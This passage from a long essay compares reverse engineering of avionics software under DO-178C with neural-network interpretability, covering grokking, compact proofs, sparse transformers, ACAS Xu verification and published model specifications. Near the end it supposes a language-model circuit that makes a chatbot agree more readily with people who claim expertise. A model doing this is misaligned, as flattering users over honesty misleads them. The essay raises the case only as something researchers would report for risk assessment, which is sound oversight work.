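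Romanski and colleagues based that claim on a comparison with figures from Capers Jones, who collected statistics on software quality. For military software developed in the ordinary order, Jones's figures give about 77 errors per thousand lines over the whole of development. To estimate how many were serious, they used Jones's figures for a typical C program, in which 5 of 39 errors, or 13%, fell into the two most serious grades. That gives about 10 serious errors per thousand lines, compared with 8 at Verocel. Jones's figures also imply about one serious error per thousand lines in the year after delivery. At that rate, Verocel's thirteen projects would have produced about 250 reports of serious errors, but Verocel received none.

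The comparison of errors before delivery means very little. Verocel put about half its problems in the top two severity grades, while Jones put 13% there, so the two probably graded severity differently. Jones also counted errors from the start of development, whereas Verocel began with code its customers had already debugged. It would be strange if debugged code still contained almost as many serious errors as ordinary projects produce from start to finish.

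The difference after delivery is too large to dismiss so easily, but Romanski and colleagues don't state how many hours the software flew or how reliably users reported problems to Verocel. The customers' own testing may also have removed errors. The figure is encouraging, but it isn't enough to conclude that reconstructed software is safer than software developed in the usual order.

*Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), another study for the FAA from later that year, is less favourable. It describes reverse engineering as labour-intensive and time-consuming, and says it "usually yields substandard results" compared with other methods of analysing safety and security. The study spends little more than a page on the subject and gives no figures to support this. It also compares reverse engineering with other methods of analysis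 rather than with ordinary development, so it doesn't directly contradict Verocel's results. However, it observes that high-integrity software often doesn't need reverse engineering, which suggests that the software most in need of reconstruction may be the least suited to it.

*Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014), from the Turkish research centre TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, provides some evidence from outside Verocel. It describes a technique with stages for planning, development and checking correctness, which its developers applied to two third-party libraries. They report that certification went 2.6 times faster, and note that having many existing test results shortens the last stage. This supports the view that reconstruction is practical for libraries, but the speedup doesn't measure the quality of the recovered requirements.

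### How little is known about why DO-178 works

Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the software meets the objectives of DO-178, and it is uncertain how much safety those objectives provide. Rushby concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well or why.

When Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. The record worsened with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

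Rushby offers a rough way to think about what certification contributes. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it operated. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the last term to 1. For Level A software to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, DO-178B would then have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about 10⁻⁹. Rushby doubts that it achieves this. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, although the programs involved had flown for far fewer than 10⁹ hours. These events suggested a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

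Aircraft also go through a great deal of testing as complete systems, for which developers take no credit under DO-178B. If this testing keeps the last term below about 10⁻³, the remaining factor is

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

On these assumptions, Level A might leave about one chance in 10,000 that the software is imperfect, rather than one in a billion. Rushby presents this as a sketch that skips several steps, including accounting for the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. Even so, it shows how much of the safety record might come from testing outside DO-178B.

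Rushby mentions other outside influences that may matter: the industry's careful investigation of accidents, the slow pace of change in aircraft design, suppliers with long experience and a culture of safety, and close supervision by manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. Their effects are hard to separate because companies don't publish their internal data. Verocel's projects probably benefited from some of these influences too, so its clean record after delivery may be due as much to its customers as to the reconstruction.

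Rushby worries that outsourcing to companies without a tradition of safety is weakening these protections. According to Verocel's announcement, reverse engineering had become popular, especially where companies outsourced certification evidence to offshore developers. If both are right, some reconstructions happen where the safeguards outside DO-178 are weakest.

The types of fault are another reason for caution. Most of the serious problems in Verocel's projects were in the code, but Rushby finds that essentially all in-service failures of flight software come from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. The two findings are compatible because Verocel counted faults that engineers caught before approval. A reconstruction could therefore remove hundreds of programming errors and still miss the kind of mistake that endangers aircraft.

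Heimdahl and colleagues agree that DO-178B has served aviation well, and describe avionics software as relatively free from errors but expensive. They polled practitioners and received 64 usable responses from 490 requests. Of the respondents, 83% considered their company's software assurance standard effective, but only 57% thought the assurance process reduced errors. Opinions from such a small, self-selected group can't establish that the standard works, and Heimdahl and colleagues accept that the field needs more data on which development methods are effective.

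Heimdahl and colleagues are particularly unsure about the coverage rule for Level A, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. For the horn's code, tests would have to show that changing either the altitude or the gear position alone can switch the horn on or off. They recommend keeping the rule until someone finds a better one, but they question whether its benefits justify the cost. Programmers can also structure their code to make the rule easier to satisfy, which may make the tests less useful.

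They also raise the concern that replacing skilled engineers with tools may remove an informal check, since engineers often notice problems while doing some other task. Nobody knows how large the loss would be, but Verocel's record suggests it could be substantial, because engineers found more than half of the serious problems mainly while writing requirements. Researchers who automate the explanation of neural networks should check whether their tools also report what looks wrong or only produce the description requested.

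### Conditions that favoured success

Verocel's projects started from code that people had written for other people to read. Such code contains clues that a neural network's weights lack. Its names and comments let a reader guess what a line is for and then check the guess, and a programmer usually had a reason for each part.

Customers also delivered complete, working programs that had already been debugged, so Verocel could usually treat odd behaviour as an exception worth reporting. Many neural networks perform their tasks well too, but good performance is less informative for a network because its developers may have no exact statement of what it should do on each input.

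The work was manageable because the code was modular and the projects were small. An engineer could take one function from a library, write its requirements, have them reviewed and move on. In a neural network, researchers first have to find parts they can study separately, and a part that looks self-contained in one test may interact with others under other conditions.

Finally, Verocel could often consult people who knew the domain or the software. About 60% of the developers in the survey had access to domain experts during reverse engineering, and the Ada project had access to the company that wrote the library. The developers of a current neural network are usually easy to find too, but they can explain only how they chose its training data and architecture, not why a particular weight has its value.

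## Whether the description shows understanding or restates the code

An engineer can translate a program into English line by line without finding out what it is for. The result looks like a set of requirements and matches the code perfectly, but Romanski and colleagues would not accept it on a reverse engineering project. They want a recovered requirement to be at a higher level than the code and to show some understanding of what the code is meant to do.

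### Too close to the code or too far from it

In ordinary development, programmers have to understand a requirement before they can write code that meets it. An engineer working backwards from code can write a requirement without that understanding, because turning a loop into pseudocode, an informal restatement of a program, takes little thought. Romanski and colleagues look for evidence that the engineer did more than restate the code. The requirement might represent the behaviour in a different form from the code, or add information such as the reason for a link between two layers.

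They also warn against the opposite fault. In one of their examples, a system requirement forbids reverse thrust when there is no weight on the aircraft's wheels. The high-level requirement sets a signal called REVERSE THRUST to TRUE when bit 7 at a certain memory address is zero. A reader can't tell whether TRUE means reverse thrust is forbidden, or whether zero means the wheels are carrying weight. Anyone who links the two requirements without finding out is assuming that the code is right. Intermediate layers would make each step easier to check, but each one adds a translation that could be wrong.

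Nobody has quantified how far requirements should be from the code. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski notes that high-level requirements need not follow the structure of the code, but low-level requirements will always be fairly close to it because programmers work directly from them. Romanski and colleagues leave reviewers to decide whether requirements are abstract enough, and say the review checklist should include a question about it. They judged the requirements for the Ada library abstract enough, but gave no measure.

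### A square root described two ways

The main practical objection to pseudocode is that tests based on it exercise only the implementation. A small invented function shows why:

```
double root(double x) {
    double r = x;
    for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
        r = (r + x / r) / 2;
    return r;
}
```

A requirement that restates the loop would read, "Set r to x. Ten times, replace r with the average of r and x / r. Return r."

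A requirement that states the behaviour might be: "For x from 0 to 1,000,000, return the non-negative square root of x, with an error of at most one part in a million. For negative x, return 0 and report an error."

A tester finds the expected result by following the loop when working from the first requirement, and from the mathematics when working from the second.

| Input | Code returns | Expected from the restated loop | Expected from the stated behaviour |
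|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,296 | about 1,296 | 1,000 |
| 0 | not a number | not a number | 0 |
| −4 | about −4.80 | about −4.80 | 0 and an error |

The code passes all four tests based on the restated loop but fails three of the four based on the behaviour. Ten rounds are too few for an input of a million, an input of zero makes the function divide zero by zero, and it has no way to handle a negative number. Tests based on the restated loop still have some use, since they would catch a compiler mistake or a later edit that cut the ten rounds to nine, but they can't show that ten was the wrong number.

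The better requirement also states the permitted error and the largest input, which the loop does not give. The engineer has to get them from a specification or an expert, as Verocel did for the precision of its Ada functions. A low-level requirement could still name the averaging method if it also gave the required accuracy.

### A network that adds on a circle

For a neural network, the equivalent of pseudocode is the full list of its multiplications and additions with the weights filled in. Anyone who has the file can print that list without understanding the network. "This network recognises cars" is too general to check against the weights without many steps in between. Interpretability researchers need descriptions between these two levels of detail, and one of their best-known examples comes from a small network that adds numbers.

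The addition is modular, so the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With 113 positions, 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer unseen pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

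Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the weights. The network places each number on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of an angle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle w × a, where w = 2πk / 113. The network combines the two numbers according to the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum, and because the angles go round a circle, the wrapping happens automatically. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score close to

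score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over a few frequencies and each αₖ is a fitted constant. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1.

This network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With every αₖ set to 1 for simplicity, three of the candidate answers to 55 + 71 score as follows.

| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five |
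|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

One frequency barely separates 13 from 21, but five frequencies separate them clearly.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer, 433 each closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activity with the values from their formulas, accuracy didn't change.

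This description is at a much higher level than pseudocode. It uses angles rather than weights and explains why the arithmetic gives the right answer. Nanda and colleagues also used it to measure how much of the method was present at each point in training. They found that the method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the network improved on unseen pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

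In avionics terms, Nanda and colleagues recovered a design. They already knew the high-level requirement, "return a + b modulo 113", because they had set the task. They note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### The layer that remained a black box

Nanda and colleagues showed what went into the layer of 512 neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons computed the output. A neuron in this layer adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. It isn't obvious how a few hundred such steps could do trigonometry.

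Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can add in two different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises these as a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles the way people read a clock, and a less familiar "Pizza" algorithm. The clock is the method that Nanda and colleagues described. A pizza network instead averages the two points on the circle. Take points at 10° and 50°. Their average lies in the direction of 30°, and doubling that gives 60°, the angle of the sum. However, the average of points at 10° and 190° is the centre of the circle, which has no direction at all. The pizza score therefore has an additional factor that shrinks to zero as the two points approach opposite sides:

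score(c) = |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input to confirm that the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does not accept this as an explanation of the layer, because a list of all its outputs compresses nothing. The objection is similar to the one about pseudocode, since the list is correct but a person could produce it without understanding how the layer works.

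Yip and colleagues looked for the mechanism in pizza networks that add modulo 59. They found that each neuron has a preferred angle φ and contributes to the output at almost exactly twice that angle. The preferred angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

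where the integral runs once round the circle and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the score the network needs.

In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons' estimate was within 3% to 5% of the exact area, depending on the frequency. They found those figures by running every input. When they used only the explanation and the weights, the tightest errors they could guarantee were 48% to 70%. A guarantee below 100% still carries some information, but the gap between the two ranges shows how much they could not explain. They say they don't completely understand the numerical integration, in particular how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

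They also explained why the clock formula fitted the scores of their supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variation against 86%. Most neurons have a weaker second frequency, at twice the main one, which helps produce the right answer where the pizza method is weakest. This had gone unexplained even though researchers thought they understood these networks quite well.

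The result held in many networks. They trained 151 from different random starting points, and in 100 of these, every neuron they counted had matching input and output frequencies. But they did not examine the clock network from the original study, so they explained the missing step only for the related network.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues took their standard of explanation from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). That paper turns an explanation into a proof that the network answers correctly on at least a certain share of its inputs. Running the network on every input always gives a proof, but that proof is as long as possible and requires no understanding. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

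The square root loop can illustrate this. Write r = √x × (1 + e), so that e is the relative error. Each round of the loop changes e to

e² / (2(1 + e)).

For x between 1 and 100, the error e starts at √x − 1, which is at most 9. A larger error before a round always leaves a larger error after it, so checking the worst case is enough. That error falls from 9 to 4.05, 1.62, 0.50, 0.084, 0.0033 and about 0.000005, with four rounds left. Ignoring rounding, this one calculation covers every number between 1 and 100. It also explains the failure at 1,000,000, where the error starts at 999 and is still 0.296 after ten rounds. Someone who had only restated the loop would have to test inputs one at a time.

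Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers use attention to control how much each part of the input influences the result. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copied the number that received the most. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the proofs with the truth. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

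| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation, within those paths | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing how the network divides into parts made the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter lost 25 points.

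The guaranteed accuracy falls because the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Each part of the network contains small numbers that look like noise. They mostly do no harm in practice, but the proof has to count the most harm they could do, and this builds up from one part to the next. Gross and colleagues call these accumulated errors "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key challenge. With one type of proof, a cruder treatment of the noise reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 61% to about 0.0003%.

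Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Measuring proof length and tightness improves on aviation's checklist question because two reviewers can compare numbers instead of impressions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations that researchers found by other methods, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. The study by Yip and colleagues also extended the original experiment, by explaining a kind of layer that its networks lacked.

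The method measures only part of what aviation requires. It needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful chatbot reply. It also can't show whether anyone understands why an aircraft needs the largest of four numbers. The published guarantees are for networks so small that a computer can try every input, so nobody needs a proof.

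### Training networks to be readable

Avionics teams can also make code easier to understand by setting a coding standard before programming starts. A reverse engineering team may have to adopt its standard afterwards. Most interpretability researchers are in a similar position, because developers trained the network without regard for readers.

OpenAI researchers have tried applying the standard from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

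They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, networks that predicted code equally well.

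The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A programmer could write the same procedure as a low-level requirement.

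A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, since two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 symbols but only 0.01 among 200. When they tried longer lists, the complete network made the mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability. This is good evidence of understanding, because they used the description to predict a fault that the original task had not revealed. The behavioural requirement for the square root was useful in the same way, because it gave the tester a reason to try a million.

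These successes came from three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand and chose because they looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. Some components had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

The loss in capability is large. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to read and better at predicting code, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Following a coding standard for avionics also takes time, but it doesn't usually prevent the software from doing its job.

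They also tried to extend some of the benefit to existing networks by training a sparse network alongside a dense one. "Bridges" at every layer translate the activity of each network into the other, so that people could study the sparse network instead of the dense one. The results were preliminary. An avionics reviewer would also want to know how closely the sparse network matched the one to be installed in the aircraft.

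*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people could explain individual weights in one of OpenAI's sparse networks, in a sparse and a dense network trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. People could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. A weight can still contribute differently to several circuits, so one explanation may not cover everything it does.

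A complete set of such explanations could still fail aviation's test, because a comment on every weight is much like a comment on every line of code. The set would provide the equivalent of readable source code with meaningful names, which is where most avionics teams start, and someone would still have to write the requirements.

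## Whether recovered behaviour is intended behaviour

An engineer can accurately describe what a program does at a high level and still get its purpose wrong. If the code for the landing gear warning horn has a threshold of 500 feet, a careful reader will write a requirement to sound the horn below 500 feet. If the aircraft needs the warning at 800 feet, the requirement will match the code and the code will pass its tests, but the crew will hear the horn too late.

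### Why intent has to come from outside the code

The argument for looking beyond the code has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Code shows what software does.
2. Approval depends on what the software should do.
3. The same code can fit several accounts of what it should do.
4. Therefore, anyone who reconstructs requirements for approval needs information about intent that the code doesn't contain.

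Few people would dispute premise 1, as long as the reader also knows the compiler and the hardware. Premise 2 follows from the vocabulary of DO-178C. AdaCore's *4. Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that a "requirement" in the standard identifies the expected behaviour of the system, the software or a part of either. A sentence that reports only what the code does doesn't meet that definition.

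Premise 3 is easier to attack, because code contains many clues about its purpose. A variable called `horn` probably controls a horn. Some mistakes are visible from the code alone. Romanski and colleagues give the example of a storage area with positions numbered 0 to 9 and a loop that runs from 1 to 10, which no programmer can have wanted. They also accept that in a simple enough system, the code may match its purpose so closely that an engineer can infer the requirements accurately.

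Reverse engineering a complex system requires more assumptions than reverse engineering a simple one, and engineers with different experience will make different assumptions. An assumption made while writing the low-level requirements passes into every document above them. Romanski and colleagues therefore distinguish real system intent, which is what the system is supposed to do, from perceived system intent, which is what the reverse engineer infers. They warn that engineers can become falsely confident in code that works and investigate it less thoroughly.

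Rugaber says in *Domain Analysis and Reverse Engineering* that knowing a program's structure isn't enough to understand the program, just as knowing English grammar isn't enough to understand an essay.

### Cases where the code was not enough

Verocel's engineers met this problem with the precision of the Ada library's mathematical functions, which they could not deduce from the code.

An invented sine function shows why. Suppose the code approximates sin x, for angles from 0 to π/2, as

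x − x³/6 + x⁵/120.

The error is largest at π/2, where the formula gives about 1.0045 instead of 1. An engineer can measure this error precisely and still not know whether 0.45% is acceptable. It might be fine for a needle on a dial, but in a calculation over 1,000 kilometres it could mean an error of 4.5 kilometres. If the engineer uses the measurement to set a required limit of 0.5%, the code will pass even if the aircraft needs greater accuracy.

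For Ada, the language manual answers part of the question. Ada Information Clearinghouse's *G.2.4 Accuracy Requirements for the Elementary Functions* reproduces the rules, which limit the relative error of trigonometric functions up to an angle that must be at least 2²⁶ (about 67 million) radians for 64-bit floating-point numbers. Beyond that angle, the language implementer decides how accurate the functions are. Romanski and colleagues don't record whether Verocel used these limits.

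In the status value example, the code has red for a warning and green for normal, but lacks the amber that the aircraft needs for a caution. A reverse engineer can discover the omission from the interface specification only if someone has added amber there. Otherwise the specification matches the code. Romanski and colleagues expect a good subject matter expert to notice the omission immediately.

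The same expert might not notice a similar omission deep inside the program. For example, a function called ALLOCATE might hand out blocks of memory that should contain only zeros. It could clear each block itself or rely on other code to have cleared it already. In the second case, ALLOCATE contains no instruction to clear the block. That omission is a mistake if the designers meant ALLOCATE to do the clearing, which an expert on aircraft warnings may not know.

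Even the system requirement isn't always enough to tell whether recovered behaviour is intended. The reverse thrust example didn't define what TRUE means for the signal or what zero means for the bit. If the software sets the signal to TRUE when the bit is zero and to FALSE otherwise, whether it blocks reverse thrust in flight depends on those two meanings.

| Meaning of TRUE | Meaning of a zero bit | Effect in flight |
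|---|---|---|
| Reverse thrust blocked | No weight on wheels | Blocked, as required |
| Reverse thrust blocked | Weight on wheels | Allowed |
| Reverse thrust allowed | No weight on wheels | Allowed |
| Reverse thrust allowed | Weight on wheels | Blocked, as required |

The code is identical in all four rows. A programmer working from the system requirement would have had to establish both facts before writing any code. According to Romanski and colleagues, they would also need to ask how quickly the bit follows the real state of the wheels and whether it could bounce between values.

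Their example of a door latch is more worrying, because the programmer knew exactly why the code was there. The requirement was that a pulse to the latch followed by a pulse to the door's actuator would open the door. This worked until engineers moved the system to a faster computer with a smaller, more sensitive latch. The old latch had enough inertia to stay open while the door started to move, but the new one closed too soon. The programmer fixed this by adding a delay loop to hold the latch open longer.

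Nobody told the subject matter expert about the change. The wire to the latch now carried current for longer and heated up, which created a fire hazard.

A reverse engineer who later found the loop could describe it correctly, and the programmer could confirm why it was there, but neither would learn about the fire hazard, because that depended on the wire. A steady current produces heat in proportion to how long it flows, so lengthening a pulse from, say, 50 to 500 milliseconds would produce ten times as much heat each time the door opened.

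### How avionics teams supply the missing intent

The main remedy is to consult subject matter experts, and Romanski and colleagues want projects to formalise the experts' work. The applicant would identify its experts to the authority, and problem reports would record which expert took part in each discussion. Engineers would write the high-level requirements so that the expert could understand them without reading code. If the expert found a useful function in them that the system requirements lacked, the team would report a system-level problem.

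Experts can also hide faults by accident. Someone who knows that the horn should sound below 800 feet might write 800 in the requirement while the code still has 500. Romanski and colleagues note that engineers who know a system well may correct its description in this way without correcting the software. A later review of the code against the requirements should reveal the difference, which is one reason to keep that review even when an expert has written the requirements.

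The second remedy is to use outside specifications. For the two programmable logic devices, Verocel obtained detailed specifications of all the components that the devices connected, including how to connect them and how they communicated. These specifications are better evidence of intent than anything an engineer infers from the code, because they can differ from it. But a component's specification covers only that component, so it won't show that the aircraft needs a caution light that nobody built.

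The latch delay was in neither the system requirements nor the expert's understanding of the system. In cases like this, Romanski and colleagues want engineers to treat any behaviour that does not trace to a higher-level requirement as a derived requirement, so that it is included in the safety assessment. Even a routine check for bad input might belong in that assessment if failing the check resets the system.

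A safety engineer who read "hold the latch open for 500 milliseconds" could work out what the longer pulse would do to the wiring without knowing why the programmer added the delay. Someone only has to notice the delay, acknowledge that no higher requirement calls for it, and judge its effect on the aircraft. This makes derived requirements the most promising of the three remedies for neural networks, whose parts have no programmer to explain them.

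### ACAS Xu, a network with a written purpose

The invented one-unit horn network has the same gap between real and perceived intent. Its weights put the threshold at about 496 feet, so a requirement recovered from them would specify 496 feet. The network stays silent at 498 feet with the gear up, and only someone who knows that the aircraft needs a threshold of 500 feet can recognise this as a fault.

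For some networks, that outside knowledge exists in great detail. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes the system's 45 neural networks as an early prototype. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

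Researchers proposed the networks as a way to compress the system's decisions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts that these decisions had filled lookup tables of several gigabytes. The tables came from a Markov decision process, a model that assigns penalties to outcomes and is used to find the action with the lowest expected penalty at each step. Because engineers trained the networks to imitate a table, a reviewer can look up what a network should advise in any situation the table contains.

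The networks must also satisfy written properties. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten of them and used a computer to try to prove that each held over a whole range of inputs. Under one property, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If a network violates a property, the computer may find a specific encounter where this happens, giving engineers a definite failure to fix.

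Researchers still use those properties to compare verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes 186 checks, with four of the properties applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check so that the whole set would fit into six hours.

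*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) goes beyond a yes-or-no result by calculating upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output. Researchers have also proved that HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems of the same type, avoid collisions when the analysis includes the aircraft's movement as well as the network's advice. Such an analysis is closer to what a certifier cares about, because a single odd advisory may be harmless if the next one corrects it.

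*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* builds on a design that keeps part of the table on the aircraft. A checking module looks for the current situation among the stored entries. If it finds a match, it uses the table's answer; otherwise, it uses the network's. For the stored situations, it no longer matters whether the network learned the right answer.

These checks compare the network's behaviour with a purpose that was written down before the network existed, so they don't depend on interpreting its weights. This makes ACAS Xu a favourable case, but its written purpose is still incomplete. A rule against advising "clear of conflict" leaves open whether to turn left or right. The table is more specific, but it covers only certain points. For example, it might advise a left turn at 3,000 feet and a right turn at 4,000 feet but have no entry for 3,500 feet, where the network will still advise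 something.

The table itself could also be wrong, for example if its designers set the penalty for an unnecessary turn too high. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats ACAS Xu as the best illustration of properties that rest on the "presumed semantics" of the training data. "Presumed" is the right word, because somebody had to decide what the numbers meant and which outcomes were bad. A reviewer of ACAS Xu can at least find and dispute those decisions.

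Interpretability could help where neither the table nor the properties specify what the network should do. If researchers found that a network relied on an odd rule for inputs between two table entries, they could send that rule to the safety assessment as a derived requirement, as the programmer should have done with the latch delay.

### Published specifications for language models

A general language model has no table of correct answers. Its closest equivalent to high-level requirements is any description its developer has published of how it should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The version current in late 2026 dates from 29 October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the Model Spec's guidance follows from five values: faithfulness to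 human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the Model Spec also has a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, dated 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed account of what Anthropic intends for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic also uses it directly in training to help generate artificial training data and rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

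Both documents state what the developer wants, which a reader of the weights could only infer. This gives people studying a language model an advantage over engineers studying a legacy program whose requirements have been lost. A certifier would still struggle to use the documents as requirements.

It can be hard to decide what counts as compliance. A tester can check the horn at 499 and 500 feet, but two reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply showed enough care. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, but someone still has to judge what a good answer looks like. The Spec's examples could help, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. If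 so, the Spec has a gap like the missing guidance for amber in the status value.

The October revision also puts more weight on people's intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI want instead of following instructions literally. This is sensible for an assistant, but it means the right output can depend on what a particular user had in mind. OpenAI can't write down in advance what each user will mean, whereas the horn's designers could settle every case before the aircraft flew.

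Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the company's earlier guidelines to new situations. Azar reports that the new constitution relies more on principles than rigid rules but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. These constraints are the part most like an avionics requirement. The developers seem to face a trade-off, since rules specific enough to test can fail in situations nobody foresaw, while broad principles cover those situations but make it harder to tell whether the model complied.

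OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, 凤凰网 reports. Guo and Wolfe call the Spec a "north star". In avionics, each known mismatch between requirements and behaviour would need a problem report, and the applicant would have to correct it or justify leaving it. A certifier can't accept a requirement as met just because the developer hopes to meet it later.

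The documents also change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on 18 August, about ten weeks before the October one. This is manageable because each version is dated and an applicant could freeze one as a baseline. The applicant would have to state which version a particular model should meet.

These specifications also describe only the model's external behaviour. In avionics, people chose both the high-level requirements and the layers between them and the code, but nobody chose the internal parts of a language model. Training produced those parts because they reduced the loss, so the existence of a part doesn't show that anyone wanted it.

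Sometimes an outside rule settles the question anyway. Gao and colleagues could call their bracket-counting circuit faulty on long lists because the rules of Python determine how many brackets a list needs. OpenAI's Spec would not settle the question as clearly if researchers found a circuit that makes a chatbot agree more readily with people who claim to be experts. Under the Spec, honesty counts against agreeing with an expert's false statement, but the Spec also has guidance on using context to understand what people want, and expertise may be relevant context. OpenAI's staff could decide whether to accept the circuit, but they would be deciding this for the first time.

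Certifiers could treat such a circuit like the latch delay. The researchers would record what it does, note that the specification does not call for it, and report it to the people who assess the product's risks. Developers could adopt this practice now for any mechanism that researchers have identified, even if they do not understand the rest of the model.

### Whether legacy code was any better

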